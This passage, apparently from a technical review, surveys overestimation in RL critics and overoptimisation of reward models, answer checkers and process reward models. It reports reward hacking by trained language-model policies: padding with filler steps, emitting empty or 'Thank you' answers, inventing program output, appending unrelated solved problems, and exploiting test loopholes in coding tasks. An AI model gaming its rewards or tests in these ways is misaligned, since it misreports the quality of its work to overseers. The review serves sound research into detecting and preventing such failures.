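| Mixture of policies | −11 | 15 million | 2,500 | 1,399 |
| Mediocre policy | −7 | 26 trillion | 885,000 | 4 |

Even the lowest of 20 critics' estimates was thousands too high. The critics all learn from the same data, so they can all be wrong in the same direction about actions missing from those data.

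Pessimism has a cost when good actions are rare in the data. Suppose that 90% of the records show an action worth 1 and 10% show an action worth 3. If the policy chooses the better action with probability p, its pessimistic value is

1 + 2p − α × [p²/0.1 + (1 − p)²/0.9 − 1]

The best choice of p is 1 when α = 0.1 but 0.28 when α = 0.5. In the second case, the policy takes the worse action most of the time, even though the data show that the other is better. Consistent with this, *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* found that CQL's performance on two simulated robots fell as the share of random data rose. *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that too much pessimism can also stop the policy from exploring a better action during online learning.

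### Large-scale and robot learning in 2025 and 2026

The experiments so far date from 1993 to 2021 and used networks that are small by current standards. Maximisation bias doesn't depend on the size of the network, but some of the remedies work differently at larger scale.

In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained policies for humanoid robots in thousands of parallel simulations, then ran them on real robots. Averaging the two critics' estimates worked better than taking the lower one. They link this to earlier evidence that taking the lower estimate does harm in networks with layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. The constant supply of fresh data probably also helps correct overestimates.

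However, Seo and colleagues report how well the robots learned but not how far the critics' estimates were from the achieved returns. Their result shows that the minimum was too pessimistic for these tasks, but the average may still have been too high. *RE-SAC* (2026), a paper on controlling bus fleets, makes a similar point. The minimum of two critics' estimates equals their average minus half the difference between them. Using the average instead therefore raises the training target, which makes the estimates worse if the average is already too high.

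More computation doesn't reliably improve a critic either. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) reports that, past some point, training a bootstrapped critic on more data per update often makes it worse, perhaps because the network fits inaccurate targets too closely. Seo and colleagues saw steady gains from larger batches, up to about 8,000 samples, so the effect depends on the setting. *TQL* (2026) attributes the poor results of larger transformer critics to a different cause, a collapse in the network's attention patterns.

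Park (2026), in *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming over Action Chunks for Steering VLA Policies*, tests a frozen critic that only selects among a robot policy's proposals. At each decision, the policy proposes 16 sequences of ten moves and the critic scores them. On 360 simulated kitchen scenes, the policy alone succeeded 49.7% of the time. Always taking the highest-scoring sequence gave 51.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Discarding sequences with unusually high scores and taking the highest-scoring of the rest gave 59.2%. This rule chose the highest-scoring of all 16 sequences in only 19% of decisions.

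Raising the number of proposals from 16 to 64 lowered success from 59.2% to 56.1%, which could be chance. When the proposals came from two different policies, the same change lowered success from 75.8% to 67.2%, below the 71.1% of the better policy alone. If the critic's errors and the proposals' quality were independent and normally distributed, extra proposals would never make the average choice worse. The drop suggests that the critic's largest errors are on unusual sequences, which a larger pool is more likely to contain. But Park didn't measure what the discarded sequences would have achieved and trained each critic only once.

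The critic's effect also depended on which policy's attempts it was trained on. When trained only on the other policy's recorded attempts, it lowered the first policy's success rate from 49.7% to 44.7%, even with the high scores discarded.

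## Experiments on reward models with a known true reward

Researchers can check a critic by running the policy, because they know the reward that the critic is meant to predict. A reward model fitted to human judgements is harder to check. Every new response needs another judgement, and tracing how quality changes over a training run takes a very large number of them. The usual solution is to replace the people with a model that can judge any number of responses:

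1. A large reward model, the *gold model*, picks the better response in each of many pairs.
2. A smaller reward model, the proxy, learns to predict those choices.
3. The policy trains on the proxy's scores alone.
4. Both models score the policy's responses throughout training.

The gold model's score counts as the true reward. If it falls while the proxy's score keeps rising, the policy is exploiting the proxy's errors. Researchers call this *overoptimisation*. For arithmetic or programming, a program that checks answers can replace the gold model.

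### The rise and fall of the true reward

The pattern first appeared with human raters in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), where people preferred a policy's summaries less once training had optimised it too far against its reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced the gold-model design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* to measure this systematically. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. They optimised the policy both by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n, which takes the response with the highest proxy score out of n.

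For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the response with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge". Out of 100, it was a sentence about a tornado. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the true reward fell from 0.48 to −0.34. The true reward for this question recovered when even more responses were sampled. Results for single questions are noisy, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves.

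Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. Gao and colleagues found that the average gain in true reward is close to

best-of-n: d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β ln d)

α governs the initial rise and β the later fall. The second formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right at the very start of training. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 well.

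Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-n, the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. The paper shows its coefficients only in plots, so the values below are illustrative.

| Method | α | β | KL divergence at the peak | True reward at the peak | KL divergence where the gain is back to zero |
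|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.6 | 0.12 | 6.25 (n ≈ 1,400) | 0.75 | 25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.6 | 0.20 | 55 | 1.48 | 403 |

Lowering β from 0.20 to 0.18 moves the second peak from a divergence of 55 to 106. A designer would therefore need very accurate coefficients to know in advance when to stop. In the table, reinforcement learning also needs a much larger KL divergence than the other method to make the same progress, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two.

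β fell smoothly as the proxy got larger, so the true reward peaked later and higher. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, while training four times on the same comparisons did not. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its true reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

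Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute most of it to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may be better in the training data, and the proxy may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it improves the answer.

*Direct alignment* methods train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, but they can also overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the true reward and found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods.

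### How much more data helps

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the peak depends on M, the number of comparisons. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest true reward that best-of-n reached at any n up to 8,192. This maximum grew roughly as √(ln M). Going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(ln M) by only a quarter.

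They derive this form from a simple model. The true rewards of responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses suits any given prompt. With a KL divergence of at most K, no method can then gain more than

σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The second term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The best of N normally distributed rewards exceeds the average by at most about σ√(2 ln N). Once K exceeds ln(1 + 2pM), more optimisation can't raise this limit. For best-of-n, K is about ln n − 1, so doubling the data makes it worth at most about doubling n.

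The fits explain 95% to 99% of the variation, but for the smallest proxy, ln M fits about as well as √(ln M). Every prompt had 300 comparisons, so the larger datasets also contained more prompts. Some of the gain may come from the greater variety of prompts.

### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble combines the scores of several proxies. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds. They combined the scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose four proxies score a bad response at 1 and the fifth scores it at 6. The mean is 2, the lowest score is 1, and the mean minus half the variance is 0. If all five proxies make the same mistake and score it at 6, all three rules give 6.

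Their gold model had 7 billion parameters. In some experiments they reversed a random quarter of its choices, because human raters disagree about a quarter of the time. With best-of-n up to n = 12,500, taking the ensemble's lowest score or using the variance rule prevented any fall in the true reward, but taking the mean did not when the labels were noisy. Compared with single proxies, the ensembles raised the final true reward by about 30% without noise and 75% with it.

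Under reinforcement learning, the same two rules only reduced the fall. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it over 3,000 training steps, with no notable loss of true reward. A single proxy needed a weight 20 times as large, which lowered the true reward considerably.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, got less encouraging results with preferences from real people. The 25 reward models they trained for each task and size were almost equally accurate on held-out data. But two models pretrained with different random seeds picked different responses from the same 16 more than half the time. Ensembles of models with different pretraining seeds worked better than ensembles whose members shared their pretraining, and both worked better than single models.

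Some reward hacking remained even with the more varied ensembles. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for general quality, and chatbots overused formulaic answers. In these cases, all the ensemble members made similar errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that an ensemble's policy converges to the one best for the members' average score, so independent errors cancel out but shared errors remain. The critics in the 20-member ensemble that overestimated the hopper's returns also shared errors.

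Part of the disagreement between the two studies may come from the labels. Coste and colleagues added label errors at random, whereas people's judgements can be wrong in consistent ways that every reward model learns.

### KL penalties and refreshed reward models

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. At any KL divergence, the true reward was about the same with or without the penalty. The penalty kept the policy from moving as far, so it could prevent the true reward from falling after its peak, but it didn't raise the peak. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings. The result is consistent with the theorems showing that a small KL divergence doesn't guarantee an improvement.

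*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes a cycle in which a gold model labels a policy's responses, a proxy reward model learns from those labels, and the policy trains on the proxy. Each new round can correct the proxy's errors on the kinds of response the policy has started to produce.

Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and every round follows the same curve from its start, the total gain is

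k × (d/k) × [α − β ln(d/k)] = d × (α − β ln d) + βd ln k

In the example with α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, splitting the distance to the peak into two rounds would raise the true reward from 1.48 to 2.50. This is an extrapolation, not an experimental result, and it assumes that distances add up across rounds and that α and β stay the same. The formula can't hold for every k, because the predicted gain grows without limit as the rounds get shorter.

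### Accurate judges that train worse policies

Many newer reward models are language models that judge which of two responses is better and write a verdict. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested such judges on short stories. A 32-billion-parameter gold model learned from Reddit votes, and judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters learned from the gold model's choices. Some judges gave their verdict immediately, and others reasoned first.

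On a fixed set of human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often at every size. But the judges that answered immediately trained the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. The average gap in peak rating was 126 Elo points, which means the higher-rated policy would win about two in three comparisons. The two types of judge also learned by different methods, so reasoning itself may not be the cause of this gap. In addition, a version of one judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

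Larger judges helped, even when they were larger than the policy. Loosening the constraint that keeps the policy near its starting point also helped. The peak rating rose from 357 at the tightest setting to 1,122 at the loosest, so over the range tested the constraint mostly held back real gains.

Larger policies peaked sooner under the reasoning judges, at about step 130 for 8 billion parameters and step 320 for 4 billion. Gao and colleagues found that policy size made almost no difference to where the peak occurred, but they measured KL divergence rather than training steps, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

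All of these ratings come from the gold model, which is learned and makes errors. It agreed with 79% of readers' votes on held-out human-written stories, but that doesn't show how well it judges a trained policy's stories. In one highly rated run, 94% of the stories had the same opening line. When a different, larger judge compared stories from the two types of policy, it preferred those from policies trained with judges that answered at once in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. The gold model also answers at once and comes from the same model family as the judges, so it may share their biases.

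Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't measure differences between the gold model and what people want. Real quality could therefore start to fall before the gold score does.

### Checkers with planted false positives

In arithmetic, an exact checker can supply the true reward. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Training with the exact checker raised the share of correct answers from about 20% to 90%. The researchers then introduced different errors into the checker that supplied the reward.

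| Planted error | Effect on the share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| Moderate random mistakes | Rises more slowly to a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Rises more slowly to a similar level |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Stalls at a lower level |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | Stalls at a lower level |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | Falls to almost zero |

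When the planted error rewarded the word "Certainly", the policy added the word and mostly kept doing the sums properly. Progress stalled because nearly every response, right or wrong, earned the reward. When the error rewarded "python", the policy wrote a program and then made up its output, a habit that conflicted with getting the answer right.

The checker's initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors than one that accepted them on both sides, but it produced worse policies.

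Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) found in *Wrong the Same Way* that it also matters how many problems share the same accepted mistake. Suppose the checker accepts 13 as the answer to 7 × 8. Rewarding 13 there changes weights that the network uses for every problem, so 13 becomes more likely elsewhere too. Training on problems where the checker rejects 13 has the opposite effect.

One experiment used a network of about 100,000 parameters and 64 multiplication problems, so the exact probability of every answer could be calculated. The checker always accepted one wrong answer per problem. Before training, wrong answers made up about 13% of the accepted ones. When the checker accepted a different mistake on each problem, training reduced this share to 2.5%. When it accepted the same mistake on all 64, the share averaged 16% after training, with large differences between runs, and at a higher learning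 rate it rose by 60 percentage points. When each problem had its own copy of the network, the result no longer depended on whether the problems shared a mistake.

Li and colleagues compared two ways of repairing a checker, each of which removed the same number of errors. Removing the mistake that all problems shared gave accuracy 8 points higher than removing the scattered mistakes, or 38 points higher at the larger learning rate. They also found that in one case a strong KL penalty lowered accuracy from 98% to 82%, because it kept the policy close to its original mix of right and wrong answers, which training would otherwise have improved.

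Errors in real test suites may be mostly scattered. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied false positives already present in a deployed set of programming tests. According to Li and colleagues, it found that rewarded wrong programs didn't become more common on individual tasks. They suggest this is because each false positive applied to only one task, but they haven't tested the explanation on large models.

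Egashira and colleagues also used the exact checker for some of the training steps, which is similar to refreshing a reward model with correct judgements. Using it on one step in ten was enough to turn a stall into a delay. With the "python" error, the same schedule only slowed the collapse, and preventing the collapse required the checker on every second step. In most cases the policy kept the rewarded habit and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

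### Policies that learn to predict their evaluator

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, examined what a policy learns before it starts to exploit its reward. They trained a 14-billion-parameter language model on programming problems. The proxy reward came from an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes, and the true reward came from a complete set. One loophole let the model pass by returning an object that counts as equal to anything the tests compare it with.

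The proxy score rose to 0.86, while the true reward peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. An experiment that ended at step 100 would have found no overoptimisation. Similarly, a remedy that seems to prevent the fall within a fixed number of steps might not prevent it in a longer run.

At each stage of training, the researchers tested the policy on programs that passed the incomplete tests but failed the complete ones. They asked whether each program was correct, whether it would pass the incomplete tests, and how the policy might exploit those tests. Two other language models graded the answers. The share of programs on which the policy answered all three questions well rose above 35% at about step 124. About 40 steps later, the policy was cheating in 25% of its own attempts.

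Scores on the questions also helped predict cheating that wasn't yet visible. Versions of the policy that cheated on less than 5% of attempts but had high scores were cheating on 37% of attempts 20 steps later, while versions that already cheated on 15% to 30% of attempts but had low scores were cheating on only 25% by then.

At step 180, Beigi and colleagues switched the reward to the complete tests. Cheating fell from 40% of attempts to 6% within 20 steps, and later to 3%, but the score on the questions stayed at about 73%. When they restored the incomplete tests after 80 steps, cheating reached 25% again in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time, so correcting the reward had suppressed the cheating without removing what the policy had learned about the tests.

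The quick return alone doesn't prove that the policy was predicting its evaluator, because it might have relearned an old exploit. A more direct test removed the network's internal signals associated with the three questions. This lowered cheating by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on ordinary programming fell only from 61% to 59%. By contrast, patching two of the three loopholes moved most of the cheating to the third.

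## Experiments on step-by-step scoring of language-model reasoning

Most of the reward models in the previous section gave a single score to a whole response. A *process reward model* scores every step of a solution, which makes it a progress measure for reasoning. Developers hoped that step scores would show where a long calculation went wrong, since a wrong final answer doesn't. Whether the scores help a policy learn depends on what they predict and on how the training algorithm combines them.

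### What the scores predict

Some process reward models estimate the probability that a step is correct. Others estimate the probability that the policy will reach the right answer after that step, which is a value function with γ = 1. These probabilities can differ widely. If a solution to a very hard problem starts by restating the question, the step is correct but the chance of success may be only 5%. An arithmetic slip is incorrect, but if the policy usually corrects it two lines later, the chance of success stays high.

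There are three ways to get the training labels. People can mark each step, which is slow and expensive, or a second language model can judge the steps. The third needs only the correct final answer. A policy continues the solution several times from each step, and the label depends on how many continuations reach that answer.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used eight continuations per step, and in one version labelled a step correct if any of them reached the right answer. If the policy recovers from a wrong step 10% of the time, this method labels that step correct with probability 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. If a problem is so hard that even a correct step leads to success only 5% of the time, the method labels that step incorrect 66% of the time.

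They trained a model on each kind of label and tested it in two ways. In the first test, the model had to find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there was none. The score is the harmonic mean of its accuracies on flawed and flawless solutions. In the second test, the model picked the best of eight solutions, and the table shows how often its choice had the right answer.

| Source of labels | Training samples | Error-finding score | Right answer, best of 8 |
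|---|---|---|---|
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Judge model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

The model trained on human labels was the best at finding errors and the worst at ranking answers, although the differences in ranking were small. None of the three models beat a majority vote among the eight answers, which was right 66.2% of the time. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. Picking such a solution counts as a success in the ranking test, so that test favours a model that overlooks the flaws.

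### The case for step scores

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known early evidence for step-by-step scoring. The researchers had people mark about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. Most of these were wrong solutions that the latest version of the process reward model had rated highly, because those reveal the most about its mistakes. A model based on GPT-4 then wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition problems. The researchers scored each solution by multiplying the reward model's probabilities that the individual steps were correct, which estimates the probability that every step is correct.

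The solution with the highest step score was right 78.2% of the time. Step scores were more accurate than both a majority vote and a reward model trained on final answers, by a margin that grew with the number of solutions. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, step scores got 72.9% right, the majority vote 61.3%, and the final-answer reward model 63.8%. The two reward models had different training data, but step scores were also more accurate in a smaller experiment that trained both models on the same solutions.

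Ranking solutions is a much milder test of learned scores than training on them. By the formula in the previous section, picking the best of 1,860 solutions corresponds to a KL divergence of only 6.5, and the policy that writes the solutions never changes. Lightman and colleagues deliberately left reinforcement learning out of their study, but still argued that step scores are inherently safer than outcome scores because they directly reward reasoning that people endorse. That argument requires the learned scores to match what people would endorse even on solutions from a policy trained on them, which the experiments didn't test.

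### Scoring a step by the change in the chance of success

*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier attempts to train on automatically labelled step scores had gained only 1 to 2% over outcome rewards. It proposes rewarding each step for the change it makes in the chance of success, and adding this to the reward for the final answer. A step that raises the chance from 20% to 50% earns 0.3, and one that restates the question earns 0.

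The chance of success has to be that of a policy other than the one being trained, called the *prover*. Training on final answers already credits each step with its effect on the trained policy's own chance of success, so adding the same quantity would only make the updates larger. A prover that is too strong doesn't help either, because it can recover from almost any step.

Suppose a good step raises the policy's chance of success from 10% to 20%. If the prover makes four attempts and succeeds if any of them succeeds, its chance rises from 34% to 59%, so the step scores 0.25. With 32 attempts, its chance rises from 96.6% to 99.9%, so the step scores only 0.03.

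Setlur and colleagues trained policies with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Adding progress rewards raised accuracy by more than 7% over training on the outcome reward alone, and reached the same accuracy with about a sixth as many samples. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both policies, even though both soon overtook it. When the progress reward was replaced with a strong prover's chance of success, the policies learned only to rephrase the question. A strong prover can succeed after any number of rephrasings, so each one earns a high reward.

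Differences in the chance of success telescope when summed over steps, as in potential-based shaping. But the algorithm credits each step only with its own change and ignores the changes that follow, so the shaping theorem doesn't apply. If the prover is good at algebra and the policy is good at geometry, the progress rewards could push the policy toward algebra on a problem it would have solved with a diagram. The paper's theorem allows for this, since the guaranteed improvement shrinks when the prover and the policy rank steps differently.

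### Sums, minimums and differences

Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards. Suppose a policy starts with a 30% chance of solving a problem and writes a correct solution in four steps, which a process reward model scores at 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. It could also pad this solution with ten needless steps that score 0.6 each, or write one harmless opening sentence that scores 0.98 and stop. The table compares three ways of turning the scores into a reward, and its last column uses the true chance of success.

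| Response | Sum of scores | Lowest score | Change in chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-step solution | 3.55 | 0.80 | +0.7 |
| The same, with ten needless steps | 9.55 | 0.60 | +0.7 |
| Opening sentence only | 0.98 | 0.98 | −0.3 |

The sum favours padding, because every step with a positive score adds to it. The minimum favours the opening sentence alone, because another step can lower the minimum but never raise it. The change in the chance of success ranks both complete solutions above the opening sentence alone. A learned estimate might still fail to reflect that the text has ended, and the opening sentence would then score 0 instead of −0.3.

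Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, observed the padding in training. They rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the sum of its step scores plus 5 for a correct answer. The model learned to add steps of a single word or an emoji. Each scored only about 0.1 to 0.2, but 40 of them at 0.13 add up to more than the 5 for a correct answer, and one response had a return of 146. Accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, was 24.9% before training. Training on the answer check alone raised it to 30.6%, while adding the summed step scores lowered it to 11.2% after one pass through the data.

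Gao and colleagues tried two fixes. The first subtracts a threshold from each score and caps the result at zero, so each step's reward is zero or negative. The second rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. The rewards from any step onward then add up to that step's own score, so padding after it adds nothing to the total. This holds even though each reward is the reverse of a progress gain and seems to encourage making the next step worse.

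Unlike potential-based shaping, this difference can still change the best policy, because the total depends on the score of the first step, and the policy writes that step. The possible harm is limited because that score is at most 1, while a correct answer earns 5. With both repairs, accuracy was 31.4%, less than one percentage point higher than with the answer check alone. That gain could be due to chance, but the repairs clearly prevented the collapse.

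### Training on the weakest step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, present PURE, a method that bases returns on the minimum of the step scores instead of their sum. Every step up to the worst one gets a return equal to the worst score, and every later step gets zero. In practice, they approximate the minimum with a weighted sum. They trained their process reward model on the human labels that Lightman and colleagues had collected.

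With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, even when the reward also included an answer check. By step 80, average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. Padding wasn't the only cause, because this scoring model gives wrong steps negative scores. In one training example, the steps that planned the solution scored positive and several that carried it out scored negative. Summing these scores made planning more likely and solving less likely, until the policy planned without ever solving the problem.

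Training with the minimum step score remained stable for more than 200 training steps. The 7-billion-parameter policy with prior training in mathematics reached a reported average of 49.3% without using any correct answers, though its five listed results average 48.3%. Training with an answer check on every problem also gave 48.3%, so the two rewards worked about equally well. This is a success for step scores, although Cheng and colleagues report the best version saved during training.

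At training step 270, the step scores rose while the share of correct answers dropped sharply. The policy had begun to output "Thank you", "Happy Birthday", or nothing. The process reward model works from left to right and scores a step without information about whether anything follows, so it treats a harmless remark as an acceptable start. This happened in every experiment that used step scores alone.

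Zhang and colleagues also found that, in several existing process reward models, a large share of the lowest scores fell on the step that states the final answer. This may explain why stopping early leads to such high reward, since a policy trained on the minimum score can avoid that low score by never giving an answer.

Cheng and colleagues also found that the way a *baseline* is subtracted can lead a policy to use too few steps. The baseline is the average reward of other responses to the same problem, and policy training usually subtracts it so that only better-than-average responses become more likely. When they subtracted an average for each step, responses with more steps had more subtracted in total. The policy then put its whole solution into one step, which left no separate steps to score. Subtracting an average for each *token*, a word or part of a word, avoided this problem.

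### High scores without correct answers

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on step scores alone and measured its accuracy separately. The problems came from the 2024 AIME, a difficult contest for high-school students. The step scores came from two publicly available process reward models. One, from Skywork, estimates the chance of success, so they used its score for the last step. The other, from the Qwen team that includes Zhang and colleagues, is designed to find the first error, so they used its lowest step score.

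| Process reward model | Reward during training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | Rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 | Near zero, with a peak of 3–4% |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | Reached 1.0 within 100 steps | Fell to 0% |

With the Qwen model, the policy answered every problem with the same sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence contains no error, so its lowest score is perfect. With the Skywork model, the policy wrote elaborate but wrong solutions.

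To find out how much of the Skywork score came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had solutions to the 2025 contest rephrased without changing the mathematics. The trained policy's solutions scored 0.641 on average before rephrasing and 0.472 after, while the untrained policy's scored 0.246. Style therefore accounts for

(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 0.169 / 0.395

or 43% of the gain. Rephrasing ordinary solutions lowered the scores of a larger Skywork model by only 0.02 on average, so rephrasing probably doesn't lower scores this much in general. The other 57% isn't evidence of better reasoning. Accuracy on the training problems hardly changed, so most of that gain probably comes from content that the Skywork model overrates.

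The process reward models also depended surprisingly little on the question. Deleting it lowered the average score by 0.07 for the Qwen model and 0.20 for the larger Skywork model.

A direct search for text that raises the score was a misleading test of which model was safer. It found text that raised the small Skywork model's average score for flawed solutions to unseen problems from 0.31 to 0.92, but found none that worked on the Qwen model. Yet ordinary training completely exploited the Qwen model within 100 steps. The search added text to existing solutions, whereas the exploit found in training was to leave the solution out.

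These experiments tested step scores under harsher conditions than most real training would. The policy was small and could solve almost none of the problems at the start. It had little chance of raising the true reward, so almost any increase in the score had to come from errors in the process reward model. The reward also lacked an answer check, which developers would normally include for problems with known answers. Cheng and colleagues trained a larger policy on easier problems, and it made real progress for more than 200 steps before it too began to write empty answers. The results of Tiwari and colleagues therefore show how completely a score can stop tracking accuracy, but they probably overstate how soon this happens with a capable policy.

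### A process reward model that explains its scores

A newer kind of process reward model writes out its check of a solution, marks each step as correct or incorrect, and then judges the whole solution. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained such a model without human labels or known answers. A 32-billion-parameter language model wrote 16 independent checks of each solution, and each step received the label that most of the checks gave it. The resulting 14-billion-parameter model then supplied the reward for a 7-billion-parameter policy, which exploited the reward model in three ways.

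The first exploit depended only on the final verdict. After failing to solve the given problem, the policy appended a different problem that it could solve, such as multiplying a small matrix by −½, and the process reward model gave the whole response a perfect score. The average reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps, while test accuracy fell to nearly zero. Three format rules stopped this: a response had to contain exactly one answer section, exactly one boxed result, and nothing after the answer.

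The second exploit appeared when the reward was 0.6 times the verdict plus 0.4 times the fraction of correct steps. Using a fraction removes the direct reward for each step, but padding a solution with correct steps still reduces the penalty for a mistake. One wrong step out of five gives a fraction of 0.8, and splitting the four correct steps into 19 raises it to 0.95. The policy solved one problem in 19 steps early in training and in 39 later, with the same correct answer. The extra steps included separate lines for reading the question and for converting each number.

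The third exploit came from dividing each step's reward by the number of steps. A correct step then earns 0.1 in a ten-step solution but 1 in a one-step solution, so the policy put its entire solution into one step. Rahman and colleagues name penalties on steps as the remedy for the second and third exploits but don't specify them, so the format rules are the only constraints that other researchers can copy directly.

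With these rules, the policy averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for training on known answers. The reward used only the final verdict, which limits the result's relevance to the debate about step scores. The result mainly supports having the reward model write out its reasoning, since a version that marked steps without explanations reached 44.1%. The process reward model was also twice the policy's size and had learned from an even larger model, so it could have passed on knowledge that an answer check doesn't contain.

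One method used the step marks successfully by reinforcing only the correct steps of solutions with above-average verdicts and discouraging only the incorrect steps of solutions with below-average verdicts. It averaged 44.0% on three benchmarks, compared with 41.1% using the verdict alone. Without the unspecified penalties, however, solutions grew steadily longer. The process reward model found few errors in very long solutions, so nearly every step counted as correct and selecting steps had little effect.

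### Step scores combined with an answer check

In 2025, DeepSeek listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts, but several controlled experiments found that these models help when an answer check limits the damage they can do. Step scores could also correct a weakness of answer checks, which give full reward to solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists this among the common forms of reward hacking.

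The table compares average accuracy under both rewards to average accuracy under the answer check alone. Gao and colleagues tested on MATH, and Cheng and colleagues tested on five benchmarks.

| Study | Policy | Use of step scores | Both rewards | Answer check alone | Before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 1.5 billion parameters | Sum | 11.2% | 30.6% | 24.9% |
| Gao and colleagues | 1.5 billion parameters | Capped differences | 31.4% | 30.6% | 24.9% |
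| Cheng and colleagues | 1.5 billion, mathematics | Minimum | 43.3% | 40.6% | 33.5% |
| Cheng and colleagues | 7 billion, general | Minimum | 47.6% | 43.8% | 38.6% |
| Cheng and colleagues | 7 billion, mathematics | Minimum | 53.3% | 48.3% | 39.5% |

In the last three rows, the combined reward included an answer check on only about 800 of the 8,000 problems. It still did better than an answer check on all of them, and the runs with step scores needed about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy. This is the strongest result in favour of step scores for a developer with few known answers.

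The size of the benefit is less certain. In the last row, 4.5 of the 5 points come from a single 40-problem benchmark, the 2023 AMC, where the policy scored 82.5% with both rewards and 60% with the answer check alone. The gains of 2.7 and 3.8 points for the other two policies are more convincing because they are spread over most of the benchmarks. These gains and the larger one that Setlur and colleagues found for progress rewards make it likely that well-designed step scores can speed up learning and improve the result.

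An answer check doesn't prevent collapse in every setup. Summing the step scores caused a collapse in both studies despite the check. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores, training with the minimum step score also collapsed, at training step 365. The policy had begun to write long, repetitive responses that still contained the right answer, so the check rewarded them. Within five updates, accuracy and reward had both dropped sharply. The researchers tried to withhold the reward from repetitive responses, but the policy began producing forms of repetition that their detector missed.

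All the policies trained in these experiments had between 1.5 billion and 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026. A larger policy might gain less from step scores because it reaches correct answers more often without them, or it might find errors in the scores sooner. The experiments can't show which effect is stronger.

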